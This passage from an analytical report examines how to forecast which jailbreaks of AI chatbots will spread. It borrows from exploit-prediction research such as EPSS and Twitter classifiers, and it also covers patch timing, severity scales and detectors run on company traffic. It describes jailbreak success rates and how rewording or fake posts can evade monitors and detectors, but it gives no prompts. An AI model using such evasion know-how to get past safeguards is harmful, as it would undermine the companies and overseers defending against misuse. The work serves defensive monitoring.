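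A related method can show which models need attention first. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared a model's answers with those of models they had already tested to predict how easily it could be jailbroken. They did not need access to the models' internals. With about 50 test prompts instead of 2,622, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with high accuracy. With so few prompts, most of the prediction came from how often the model failed those prompts. The method helps a public body decide which companies to warn, but it does not rank jailbreaks.

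None of these studies tracked what people shared, but the 2023 data allow a rough check of whether jailbreaks that test well also spread well. On the March version of GPT-3.5, 37 of the 55 prompts from large families (67%) succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 50 of the 129 from smaller families (39%). If a monitor flagged every prompt above 80%, a flag would multiply the odds of belonging to a large family by 67/39, or about 1.7. Assuming each prompt is typical of its family, a flag would raise the chance from the base rate of 8.4% to about 14%. The invented forecaster in the earlier examples, which was wrong about one cascade in five, raised it to 27%.

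On this evidence, a jailbreak's effectiveness weakly predicts whether it will spread. Many prompts that worked well stayed obscure, including 16 of the 129 with success rates above 95%. Testing is much better at showing whether a jailbreak works today and on which models. A company deciding what to fix needs to know that first, and can then use sharing data to choose among the jailbreaks that work.

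### A patch partway through the forecast

The growth model can represent a patch as a sudden fall in the branching factor. Let the factor be n₀ until the patch, at time τ after the forecast, and n₁ from then on:

λ(t) = μ + n(t) × Σ h(t − tᵢ), with n(t) = n₀ before τ and n₁ after it.

Suppose that no shares come from outside, so μ is zero, and that delays follow the exponential kernel h(u) = βe^(−βu), with an average of 1/β. If D direct reshares would be on the way without a patch, the expected number of further shares has two parts:

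before the patch: D / (1 − n₀) × (1 − e^(−β(1 − n₀)τ))

after the patch: (n₁ / n₀) × D × e^(−β(1 − n₀)τ) / (1 − n₁).

The first part approaches the earlier formula, D/(1 − n₀), if n₀ is below 1 and the patch never comes. The second part counts people who still share the prompt after it stops working well. The table uses D = 10, an average delay of one day and n₁ = 0.2.

| Patch arrives | Further shares if n₀ = 0.9 | Further shares if n₀ = 1.1 |
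|---|---|---|
| After 2 days | 20 | 25 |
| After 5 days | 41 | 69 |
| After 10 days | 64 | 178 |
| Never | 100 | No limit |

Without a patch, a cascade with a branching factor of 0.9 fades and one with a factor of 1.1 explodes, but the difference hardly matters if the model is patched after two days. Short lifetimes therefore make the forecast less sensitive to the branching factor, which is very hard to estimate. But the forecaster then has to predict the date of the patch, and early shares contain little information about that. Even SEISMIC would detect a patch only afterwards, because it estimates changes in infectiousness from past retweets.

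A successful rewording would add a third phase, in which the branching factor rises again. If the monitor's matching rule puts the reworded prompt in a different family, it will look as if the old cascade has ended and a new one has begun.

### Spreading and patching as competing risks

Competing-risk models can account for an uncertain patch date. Doctors use them when a patient could die of one disease before another has time to develop. For jailbreaks, the model could estimate how likely a prompt is to reach a third online community before a patch stops it from working.

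Let a be the daily rate at which unpatched jailbreaks reach their third community, and b the daily rate at which companies patch those that haven't yet done so. If both rates are constant, the chance that a jailbreak spreads before a patch and within T days is

a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T)).

The fraction is the chance that a jailbreak spreads before it stops working, and the rest of the formula is the chance that either happens within T days. With a = 0.02 and a horizon of 28 days, the result depends heavily on how long jailbreaks last.

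| Average time until a patch | Patch rate b | Chance of spreading first, within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| No patch possible | 0 | 43% |
| 200 days | 0.005 | 40% |
| 7 days | 0.143 | 12% |
| 3 days | 0.333 | 6% |

A forecaster who learned from jailbreaks that lasted 200 days would predict a 40% chance of spreading for one that lasts a week, more than three times the correct figure. The standard methods for censored records, which drop jailbreaks from the data at the moment they are patched, would also give too high an estimate. They would give 43%, because they estimate the proportion that would spread if nobody patched anything.

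The two rates may also depend on each other. A company is more likely to notice a jailbreak that spreads quickly, so early speed could raise both a and b. If a fast prompt has twice the spreading rate (0.04) but companies patch such prompts after two days on average, its chance of spreading before it is patched is 7%, lower than the 12% for the slower prompt with a week to spread. The November 2023 update fits this idea, since it reduced the average success rate by 85% for the large families and 75% for the smaller ones. But the larger drop may instead be because prompts in the large families had more recognisable wording. A forecaster should estimate the effect of early speed on each rate separately, because a single model of spread would mix the two effects.

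Since a patched technique can work again with new wording, a fuller model would have three states (working, patched and working again) and a rate for each move between them. Estimating those rates requires testing each jailbreak every day or two to record when it worked and when it failed. The first retest in the *PrompTrend* plan is after seven days, so it could miss both changes if a jailbreak stopped working on day two and a reworded version appeared on day five.

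## Forecasting software attacks from online discussion

Nobody appears to have tested a forecast of which jailbreaks will spread, but security researchers have more than ten years of results on a similar problem, predicting which software flaws attackers will use. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Most publicly reported vulnerabilities have a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, is CVE-2014-0160.

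Organisations want forecasts because they cannot install every patch at once. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities each month. Attackers ignore most of the rest, but the ones they exploit can do serious damage. *Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources* (Almukaynizi, 2019) describes the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which affected more than 140 million people. The attackers used a flaw that had been patchable long before the breach.

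### Early warnings on Twitter

In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) collected tweets containing "CVE" from February 2014 to January 2015. They found 287,717 that named a specific vulnerability, and studied the 5,865 vulnerabilities that became public during that period. To find out which ones attackers had used, they checked the signatures that Symantec's security products use to recognise attacks. Only 77 (1.3%) appeared there.

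The researchers trained a classifier on 67 features. Of these, 31 were words such as "exploit" and "patch", and 12 described the tweets and the accounts that posted them, such as the number of retweets and the average age of the accounts. Another 17 came from public vulnerability databases, and seven from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVSS does not estimate whether anyone will exploit the flaw, and its precision stayed below 9% when used on its own.

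Sabottke and colleagues measured lead time by feeding the tweets to their classifier one at a time. At a setting with 45% precision, it flagged exploited vulnerabilities a median of two days before the first attack in Symantec's records. An alert multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 60, compared with 4 for the invented forecaster in the earlier examples.

The two-day lead is relative to one company's records, and the attacks may have begun earlier. Some of the most informative accounts belonged to computer repairers posting about viruses they had found in their shops. The word "patch" was a useful sign partly because people urge others to update once attacks have started. The classifier was therefore partly detecting attacks already under way. In about 20% of cases, it could not have given an early warning because the first tweet came after the signature.

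Its accuracy may also be overstated. Sabottke and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests used training and test data from the same months, because 77 successes were too few to divide by date. According to Almukaynizi, researchers who later examined Twitter-based methods judged them too inaccurate to help organisations decide what to patch.

Most vulnerabilities also attracted little discussion. The median was 14 tweets, and nearly half of the exploited ones had fewer than 50. Heartbleed had more than 25,000. The classifier flagged it three hours after the first tweet, well before the first detected attacks, which came 21 hours after disclosure. With precision lowered to about 25%, it would have flagged Heartbleed after ten minutes. But accepting more false alarms did not always bring much earlier warnings.

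### How many false tweets it takes

Anyone can post on Twitter, so Sabottke and colleagues simulated three kinds of adversary who try to mislead the classifier.

| Adversary | What it can fake | Effect on average precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Blabbering" | Random CVE numbers and security words | Stays above 50%, even after a million tweets |
| "Word copycat" | The wording and number of tweets about exploited flaws | Falls to 30% |
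| "Full copycat" | Also followers, friends and posting history | Falls to about 20% after more than 300,000 tweets |

These figures come from a different test from the 45% above, so they are useful only for comparing adversaries with each other. Careful imitation did much more damage than random noise, which had a limited effect. Imitation was also cheap, since 15,000 ready-made accounts cost less than $300 in February 2015, although accounts with a convincing history would have cost more.

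The full copycat needed slightly more fake tweets than there were genuine ones that year. Jailbreak data are far smaller. Shen's team found 1,405 jailbreak prompts in a year, so an attacker could match them with as many fake posts. Planting votes would take even less effort.

Two defences helped. Using features from outside Twitter, which the adversary could not change, kept precision above that of CVSS alone. Using only the most informative fifth of users would exclude most newly bought accounts, and the classifier performed about as well with them as with all users. The simulated adversaries could add tweets but not remove anyone else's, whereas people who share jailbreaks can also hide the genuine posts.

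### Predictions from hacker forums

Almukaynizi used a wider set of sources, including discussions on dark-web forums, an archive of exploit code and a company programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. The outcome was again whether Symantec had a signature for an attack. The dissertation measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

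The model's F1 score was more than double that of the standard industry method. Almukaynizi then mapped the links between forum users and added features describing who had mentioned each vulnerability. These features raised sensitivity by more than 19% with no loss of precision.

Other studies differ on how much the network matters. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) used the reply network of dark-web forums to predict day by day whether an organisation would face two types of attack. Discussions that mentioned vulnerabilities were better predictors than users' positions in the network or the amount of posting. Santana Marin (2020), in *A Hacker-Centric Perspective to Empower Cyber Defense*, found social indicators crucial to a model that predicted attacks. The findings are compatible if a user's position has little predictive value by itself but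 helps to show which technical discussions to take seriously.

The text of the discussions can also help predict attacks. *DarkEmbed*, which turns dark-web posts into embeddings, predicted with an F1 score of 0.74 which vulnerabilities attackers would use. A model with 74% precision and 74% sensitivity would have the same score. Like precision, F1 tends to fall when successes are rarer.

Santana Marin also studied adoption, which is closer to the spread of jailbreaks, partly by looking for rules about who posts after whom on a forum. For example, if two particular members have posted, a third may tend to post soon afterwards. These rules reached a precision of up to 0.78. They require people who interact repeatedly, but 78.7% of the accounts in the 2023 jailbreak data shared a jailbreak only once. The rules might work for the 28 most persistent accounts, but could not be learned from the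 rest.

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a software vulnerability within the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target does not have the flaw. EPSS covers nearly every vulnerability on the CVE list. More than 170 experts developed it through FIRST, an international association of security teams, which publishes new scores every day.

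Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version. Four organisations with sensors on networks around the world supplied its attack data, recording attempts against 12,243 vulnerabilities over six and a half years. The model uses 1,477 inputs and combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

| Inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected software | 1,096 |
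| Type of programming weakness | 188 |
| Key phrases in the official description | 147 |
| Number and kinds of references on the CVE list and in the US database | 17 |
| Components of the severity score | 15 |
| Presence in security-testing tools | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
| Presence on lists of notable or exploited vulnerabilities | 3 |
| Number of tweets in the past 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 |
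| Age | 1 |

The researchers trained EPSS on data up to 31 October 2022 and made forecasts on 1 December. At the threshold with the best F1 score, EPSS flagged 3.5% of all vulnerabilities, with a precision of 78.5% and a sensitivity of 67.8%. CVSS, at its own best threshold, had a precision of 6.5% and a sensitivity of 32.3%. The base rate was about 4%, so a flag from EPSS multiplied the odds of exploitation by more than 80, and a flag from CVSS multiplied them by about 1.6.

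A new jailbreak is harder to forecast than these results suggest. Attackers tried to use almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022, about two thirds of those in the entire record, so many of the correct forecasts were probably for vulnerabilities that attackers had already been using. EPSS is useful for those because many organisations still have not patched them, but a new jailbreak has no history of use.

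EPSS also predicts whether there will be any attempt at exploitation, even an isolated one. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of exploits reached more than one in ten organisations. If that also held for the December 2022 data, the base rate for attacks that widespread would be below 0.2% instead of 4%, and precision would probably be much lower.

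The fifth and current version of EPSS dates from June 2026 and rates more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.025. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. The measure appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores the base rate. The third version scored 0.78 on that measure in 2022, but the base rate was higher then and the records of attacks have since changed, so the fifth version's lower score does not mean that EPSS has become worse.

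Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives a more practical comparison from the previous version's release. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all flaws, including about three quarters of those that attackers went on to use. With EPSS, it could fix roughly as many of the flaws attackers used by fixing only 6% of all flaws.

### How much the discussion adds

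Sabottke and colleagues reached higher precision with Twitter features than with severity scores and databases. Online discussion has a smaller role in EPSS, which has much better technical data. Jacobs and colleagues measured how much each input moved the EPSS scores. The number of references on the CVE list had the largest influence of any single input, followed by two phrases in the official descriptions ("remote attackers" and "code execution") and the presence of code in a public exploit archive. Among groups of inputs, published exploit code had the most influence.

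Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy EPSS would lose without its three Twitter inputs. The fourth version added mentions from hundreds of websites and feeds along with many other changes, so its overall results cannot show how much those mentions helped.

Some of the technical inputs also reflect what people share online. The number of references partly measures how much people have written about a flaw, and much exploit code is on GitHub, where people published 1,591 exploits in 2022. The evidence suggests that general discussion is less informative than a specific, usable contribution, but this may not apply to jailbreaks. Only about 13% of the vulnerabilities in the EPSS data had published exploit code, so its presence is a good way to distinguish between them. A shared jailbreak prompt is already the equivalent of exploit code, so nearly every item on a monitor's list would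 have this feature.

Packaging a jailbreak into a tool or a paid service may be a better equivalent. A rule that flagged every vulnerability in Metasploit, a toolkit that lets people run exploits without writing them, had a precision of 60.5% but caught only 14.9% of the vulnerabilities that attackers used. A monitor for jailbreaks could record such packaging as a sign of future use.

### Software flaws and jailbreaks compared

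| | Software flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A CVE number that posts, patches and attack records can all cite | None in general use; researchers group prompts by similarity |
| Evidence of use | Network sensors record attempts by date | Mostly in AI companies' private logs |
| Fixes | Usually public and dated, but each organisation has to install them | Often unannounced; a company can update a hosted model for everyone |
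| Useful life | Often years, on unpatched systems | Perhaps a week on hosted models; longer on downloaded ones |
| Who discusses them | Defenders and victims as well as attackers | Mostly people who want the jailbreak to keep working |
| Known cases | More than 318,000, of which attackers use about 12,000 in a month | 131 prompt families in the 2023 data, 11 of them large |

A shared identifier makes forum data much easier to use. A CVE number shows which software flaw a thread is about, however people word their posts. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) filtered hacking-forum threads for these numbers, then trained a model to label each thread as a proof of concept, a weaponised exploit or actual exploitation. But some people omit or mistype the number. Sabottke and colleagues found that 11 of the 47 vulnerabilities that seemed to appear on Twitter before their disclosure were typing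 errors.

Researchers could number jailbreak techniques to make their records easier to combine. But forum users would have little reason to cite the numbers, so someone would still have to match reworded prompts to the right technique. Nicknames are a poor substitute because several families of jailbreaks share the name "DAN". The three labels would be easier to reuse. A monitor could separate posts that ask for a jailbreak, posts that supply one and posts that report using it.

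The lack of public records of jailbreak use is harder to overcome. EPSS's forecasts can be checked and improved because sensors report which vulnerabilities attackers tried to use. Most sensors recognise only attacks that already have a signature, and they miss many attacks on devices such as cars, but their reports still record attacks separately from online discussion. Without access to an AI company's logs, a jailbreak forecaster would have to use later posts as the outcome, so it could learn to predict only further posting.

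The forecasts also serve different people. EPSS mainly helps organisations choose which existing patches to install, and a flaw can stay dangerous for years on systems that nobody has updated. A jailbreak forecast would help an AI company, which has to create the fix itself but can then protect all users of a hosted model at once. A high score for an old, well-known jailbreak would therefore be much less useful than one for an old software flaw, except for models that people have downloaded.

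In both fields, valuable information is moving out of public view. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of it with DarkBot, a system of language models that joins forum threads and asks questions. In 20 matched pairs of topics, the threads DarkBot joined gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat information over seven days than those it didn't. A forecaster should exclude such threads from its counts, because the questions, not growing interest, prompted the extra replies.

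### Methods a jailbreak forecaster could borrow

A forecast's horizon should fit the decision it informs. The first version of EPSS predicted exploitation within a year of disclosure, but its users said this was of little help in planning their next round of patches, so the second version switched to 30 days. The same reasoning supports a horizon of a few days for jailbreaks on hosted models.

The test by Jacobs and colleagues is also a good model for evaluating jailbreak forecasters. It ran forward in time, left a month between the training data and the forecast date, and reported precision and sensitivity instead of accuracy. Its forecasts were well calibrated, but 11 large families are too few to check a jailbreak forecaster's calibration closely.

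Even a good forecasting model needs regular retraining. Empirical Security reports that the third version of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years as conditions changed. A model that forecasts which jailbreaks will spread would probably lose accuracy faster, because AI models and the places where people share prompts can both change within months.

Forecasters should also watch for attackers reacting to the scores. Jacobs and colleagues warn that attackers might post misleading material to influence EPSS, or turn to flaws with low scores because defenders leave them unpatched. They knew of no evidence that either had happened. Jailbreak users could switch more easily because they can reword a prompt in minutes, while an attacker who switches to another software flaw may need a new exploit.

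## How a monitor could use an uncertain forecast

EPSS scores are useful because an organisation can compare the chance of an attack with the work of installing a patch. A monitor can treat jailbreak alerts the same way. Even if most are wrong, they can be worth checking when each check takes little work and missing a jailbreak would do a lot of harm.

### When an alert is worth a review

Weather forecasters express this as the cost-loss rule. If a review costs C and prevents a loss L whenever the jailbreak would have spread, the monitor should review a jailbreak when its probability of spreading, p, satisfies

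p > C / L.

The forecaster in the earlier example raised 206 alerts about 1,000 new techniques, and eight were correct. Suppose a review takes 2 hours and early action on a jailbreak that would have spread saves 100 hours of later work. The threshold is then 2/100, or 2%.

| Policy | Average chance of spreading | Hours spent | Hours saved if early action prevents the whole loss | Hours saved if it prevents a quarter |
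|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 206 alerts | 3.9% | 412 | 800 | 200 |
| Review all 1,000 techniques | 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

Reviewing only the 206 alerts gains a net 388 hours, even though 198 of them are false alarms. Reviewing all 1,000 techniques loses a net 1,000 hours, because each of the other 794 has only a 0.25% chance of spreading.

The gain is this large only if early action prevents the whole loss. A company may find a jailbreak early and still take weeks to fix it, or users may reword it after the fix. If early action prevents only a quarter of the loss, each correct alert saves 25 hours, the threshold rises to 8%, and reviewing the alerts takes 212 hours more than it saves. Reviewing them breaks even if early action prevents just over half of the loss.

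The highest-ranked alerts may still be worth reviewing. If the top 40 included five of the eight correct ones, reviewing them would take 80 hours and save 125. This requires well-calibrated probabilities, since every alert would pass either threshold if the model gave each jailbreak an 80% chance of spreading.

The rule also shows when a monitor doesn't need a forecast. If an automatic test takes six minutes of staff time and saves the same 100 hours, its threshold is 0.1%. Even techniques without an alert have a higher chance of spreading than that, so the monitor should test all 1,000. A new filter that takes 20 hours to build has a threshold of 20%, far above the average chance of spreading for techniques with an alert. With these numbers, an alert changes the decision only for actions that take between about 15 minutes and four hours.

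### Why popularity is a poor guide to priority

The calculation so far treats every jailbreak that spreads as equally harmful, but a technique that a few people use to get help with a weapon can do more harm than one that thousands use to make a chatbot swear. The most dangerous jailbreaks may also be the least common, because they are harder to find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

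In June 2026, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its launch. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the cause was an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of hacking tasks. A ranking of jailbreaks by number of copies would have put this one near the bottom.

A better priority score would estimate the expected harm:

expected harm = expected attempts × chance that an attempt works × harm per working attempt.

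The forecast helps estimate the number of attempts, tests on current models give the chance of success, and a severity scale gives the harm. The numbers in this table are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Technique | Expected attempts | Chance that an attempt works | Harm per working attempt | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, yields mild content | 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 5,000 |
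| Rarely shared, enables grave harm | 20 | 30% | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Popular, aimed at grave harm, no longer works | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 |

The initial *PrompTrend* score from Gasmi and colleagues adds its parts with equal weight, so great popularity can make up for little harm. If a monitor multiplies the parts instead, a jailbreak that never works scores zero however popular it is. Poor testing could then give a working jailbreak a score of zero, so the monitor should enter zero only after trying several wordings.

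### Severity scales from 2026

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks in mid-2026, when it restored access to Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and the company adds up scores on four axes to set the level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
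- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

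A monitor should estimate harm from the capability and breadth scores and use the forecast in place of the discoverability score. Multiplying this level by the forecast would count spread twice, because a public technique already gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

A monitor also needs to convert the levels into amounts of harm. Anthropic intends each level to be "several times more serious than the last". A CJS-4 jailbreak therefore counts 27 times as much as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 1,000 times as much if it means ten. The monitor should check whether its ranking changes depending on which multiplier it uses.

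The severity of the same jailbreak can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The capability gain would have been high in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it is zero today because every scanner detects it. A monitor therefore has to rescore old jailbreaks as other tools improve.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed another scale in November, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, for a programme that pays people who report jailbreaks, based partly on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily someone can redirect it to other harmful tasks. The number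 of vendors is useful to a monitor because no single company can stop a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to software vulnerability scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, for lessons about these proposals. One lesson from the EPSS results is to estimate severity and likelihood separately, because CVSS severity predicted exploitation poorly. A monitor that records the two separately can also check which estimate was wrong.

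The chance that an attempt works depends heavily on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt gets past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Because these rates are averages over many attacks, a monitor can use them as a starting estimate for a new jailbreak until it has tested that jailbreak.

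### Looking for jailbreaks in a company's own traffic

Instead of forecasting, an AI company can look for jailbreaks in the prompts it receives. Piet and colleagues built two detectors for this and tested them on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023.

The researchers trained the first detector, a classifier that reads only the prompt, on one month of human-labelled examples. Without retraining, its false negative rate (the share of jailbreaks it missed) rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as jailbreaks changed. They then had the detector label each week's new prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

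Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to label this week's prompts correctly. Starting with one week of human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while one retrained on correct labels missed 0.2%.

The other detector, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the software separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's request and tries it with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the prompt. This method needs no training, but at a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers.

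Active monitoring did better on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested both detectors on prompts from two computer-generated attack methods that were absent from the training data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% from one method and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

The false positive rates matter more in real traffic, where jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are working jailbreaks.

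| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 958 | 999 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 997 | 999 |
| Active monitoring | 959 | 9,990 |

About half of the weekly detector's flags would be correct, compared with 9% for active monitoring and 3.9% for the forecaster. Weekly detection and active monitoring are easier than forecasting because they only require recognising a jailbreak that someone is already using.

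The test was also easier than real use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were the simulated choices from Jailbreak Chat, so each of the site's 76 prompts appeared about 40 times on average, usually with a different harmful request. Much of the 99.7% detection rate may reflect this repeated wording. Piet and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would stay the same and that attackers would not try to evade the detector, but neither assumption would hold for long at a large AI company.

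Traffic shows how many accounts use a jailbreak, what they ask for and whether the model complies. It includes people who got the prompt from a private server or a paid service, whom a forum monitor would miss. A company could also forecast growth from its traffic by counting the new accounts that use each prompt family every day.

A company can learn some things from forums that it can't learn from its own traffic. It can read about a jailbreak before anyone tries it on its models, learn why users think it works, and see where they plan to go after a patch. Forums also cover rival companies' models and those that people run on their own computers, which send the company no traffic. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a way for its members to share threat information, which could partly fill this gap. However, its six members don't include xAI, whose Grok was the main model behind the criminal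 chatbot Kriminal.

For a company with good detectors, a forum forecast mainly gives early warning and helps rank what the detectors find. Outsiders without access to traffic have to rely on forums much more.

### How acting on a forecast spoils the record

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose the company reviews the 206 alerts and patches all eight techniques that would have spread, and the patches stop six of them. Only two of the 206 alerts will then count as correct, a precision of 1% instead of 3.9%. The forecaster will also seem to have caught only two of the four techniques that spread, when it had flagged eight of the ten that would have spread without the patches. If someone retrains the model on this record, it will learn to associate its best warning signs with techniques that don't spread.

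A public warning may also make a wrong forecast come true by sending curious readers to a jailbreak that would otherwise have faded.

The simplest remedy is to log every intervention. For each technique, the monitor should record when anyone tested it, patched a model against it, removed a post about it or warned another company, and which models or sites were affected. The monitor can then mark a technique as "patched on day three" instead of "failed to spread", but the log can't show what would have happened without the patch.

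Randomising the order of reviews can help answer that question. One person working 40 hours a week would need about ten weeks to review 206 alerts, so many have to wait anyway. The monitor could choose at random which low-severity alerts to review immediately and which to leave for four weeks. The waiting group would show how often alerts come true without early action, and the difference between the groups would show how much early action prevents, which the cost-loss calculation depended on heavily.

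The monitor should never delay patching a severe jailbreak to run an experiment. It should also randomise whole techniques rather than individual prompts, because a patch for one wording may block another wording in the waiting group.

Such an experiment would take a long time, because the monitor would need about 420 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 1% in the proportion of flagged techniques that spread. At 206 alerts per 1,000 techniques, filling both groups would require more than 4,000 new techniques. A smaller experiment could still provide a rough estimate of the forecaster's true precision, but not of the effect of early action.

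### Costs to other people

The 2 hours per review cover only the monitor's own time. If each review also burdened other people by the equivalent of another 2 hours, the threshold would rise to 4%, and reviewing the 206 alerts would take the equivalent of 824 hours to save 800.

Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. Members of a small chat server may expect only each other to read their posts, even if anyone can join. Gasmi and colleagues limited their Discord collection to public servers, but their system is designed to store 47 fields of information about each item. A forecaster needs much less. It has to know whether two copies came from different accounts, but not who owns them, so a monitor could replace each account name with a code and delete the original. Searching an AI company's traffic is more intrusive, because users' private conversations can include medical or family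 matters unrelated to jailbreaks.

Monitoring can also discourage security research. Researchers post, test and discuss jailbreaks for good reasons, and a forecaster that gives weight to an account's past successes would rank the most productive researchers as the most dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that testing safeguards can already break companies' usage policies, that promises not to penalise good-faith researchers may not cover this testing, and that confidentiality agreements limit what researchers can publish. A monitor can reduce the harm by acting against the jailbreak rather than the account. Companies can also give researchers a safe place to report what they find. For example, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

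When a company responds with a stricter filter, it also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless hacking-related requests to Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger than for earlier models. If a company used the forecaster above and tightened its filters after every alert, 96% of those changes would be responses to false alarms.

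A monitor that publicly names a technique tells attackers what to look for, so it should privately alert the affected companies before publishing anything. Once a fix is in place, it can describe the kind of harm and the models affected without giving the prompt's wording. However, keeping the warning private at first leaves companies and researchers who weren't alerted exposed for longer.

### A test that runs forward

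No one has yet shown that a jailbreak forecaster would save a monitor any time. In a convincing test, researchers would fix the rules first, forecast the spread of new techniques, then wait and measure how much each one spread.

The forecaster would issue a probability for every technique 24 hours after its first appearance, at horizons of 3, 7 and 28 days. Each day it would publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the forecasts, and publishing it would not advertise any jailbreak in the meantime. Staff who patch models should not see the forecasts during the test, because their response could affect the outcomes. The exception would be severe jailbreaks, which the forecaster would report immediately and the researchers would analyse separately.

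Before the test begins, the researchers should publish the software that determines whether two prompts use the same technique, along with its thresholds. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, argues that results are hard to reproduce when categories overlap or when no fixed rule assigns each jailbreak to a category. It also warns that well-known styles can displace less visible ones in test collections. The researchers should therefore include every technique the software finds and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

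A complex model is worth maintaining only if it beats a simple baseline, which would rank techniques by the number of new copies in the second half of the 24-hour window. If a prompt had two copies after 12 hours and five after 24, its score would be three. This baseline uses the most informative single measurement from the Facebook study and needs no training.

The researchers would count the online communities that each technique reached in public, and AI companies would count the accounts that used it. Companies could run the matching software on their own logs and share only weekly totals, so no conversations would leave the company. Comparing the two counts would reveal private sharing and paid services, as well as techniques that people post but rarely use. Companies would also report the dates of their patches, so that the researchers could tell whether a technique faded on its own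 or a patch stopped it.

The researchers should calculate the final score in hours saved, using the cost-loss rule with several values for the time a review takes and the share of the loss that early action prevents. An alert that arrives after the technique has spread widely should count as review time with no saving. If the forecaster found eight of ten successes and the baseline found seven, both with 206 alerts, the forecaster would save 100 more hours, but that difference would depend on a single jailbreak. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how many successes they need and run the test until they have them, even if that takes several years or data from several companies.
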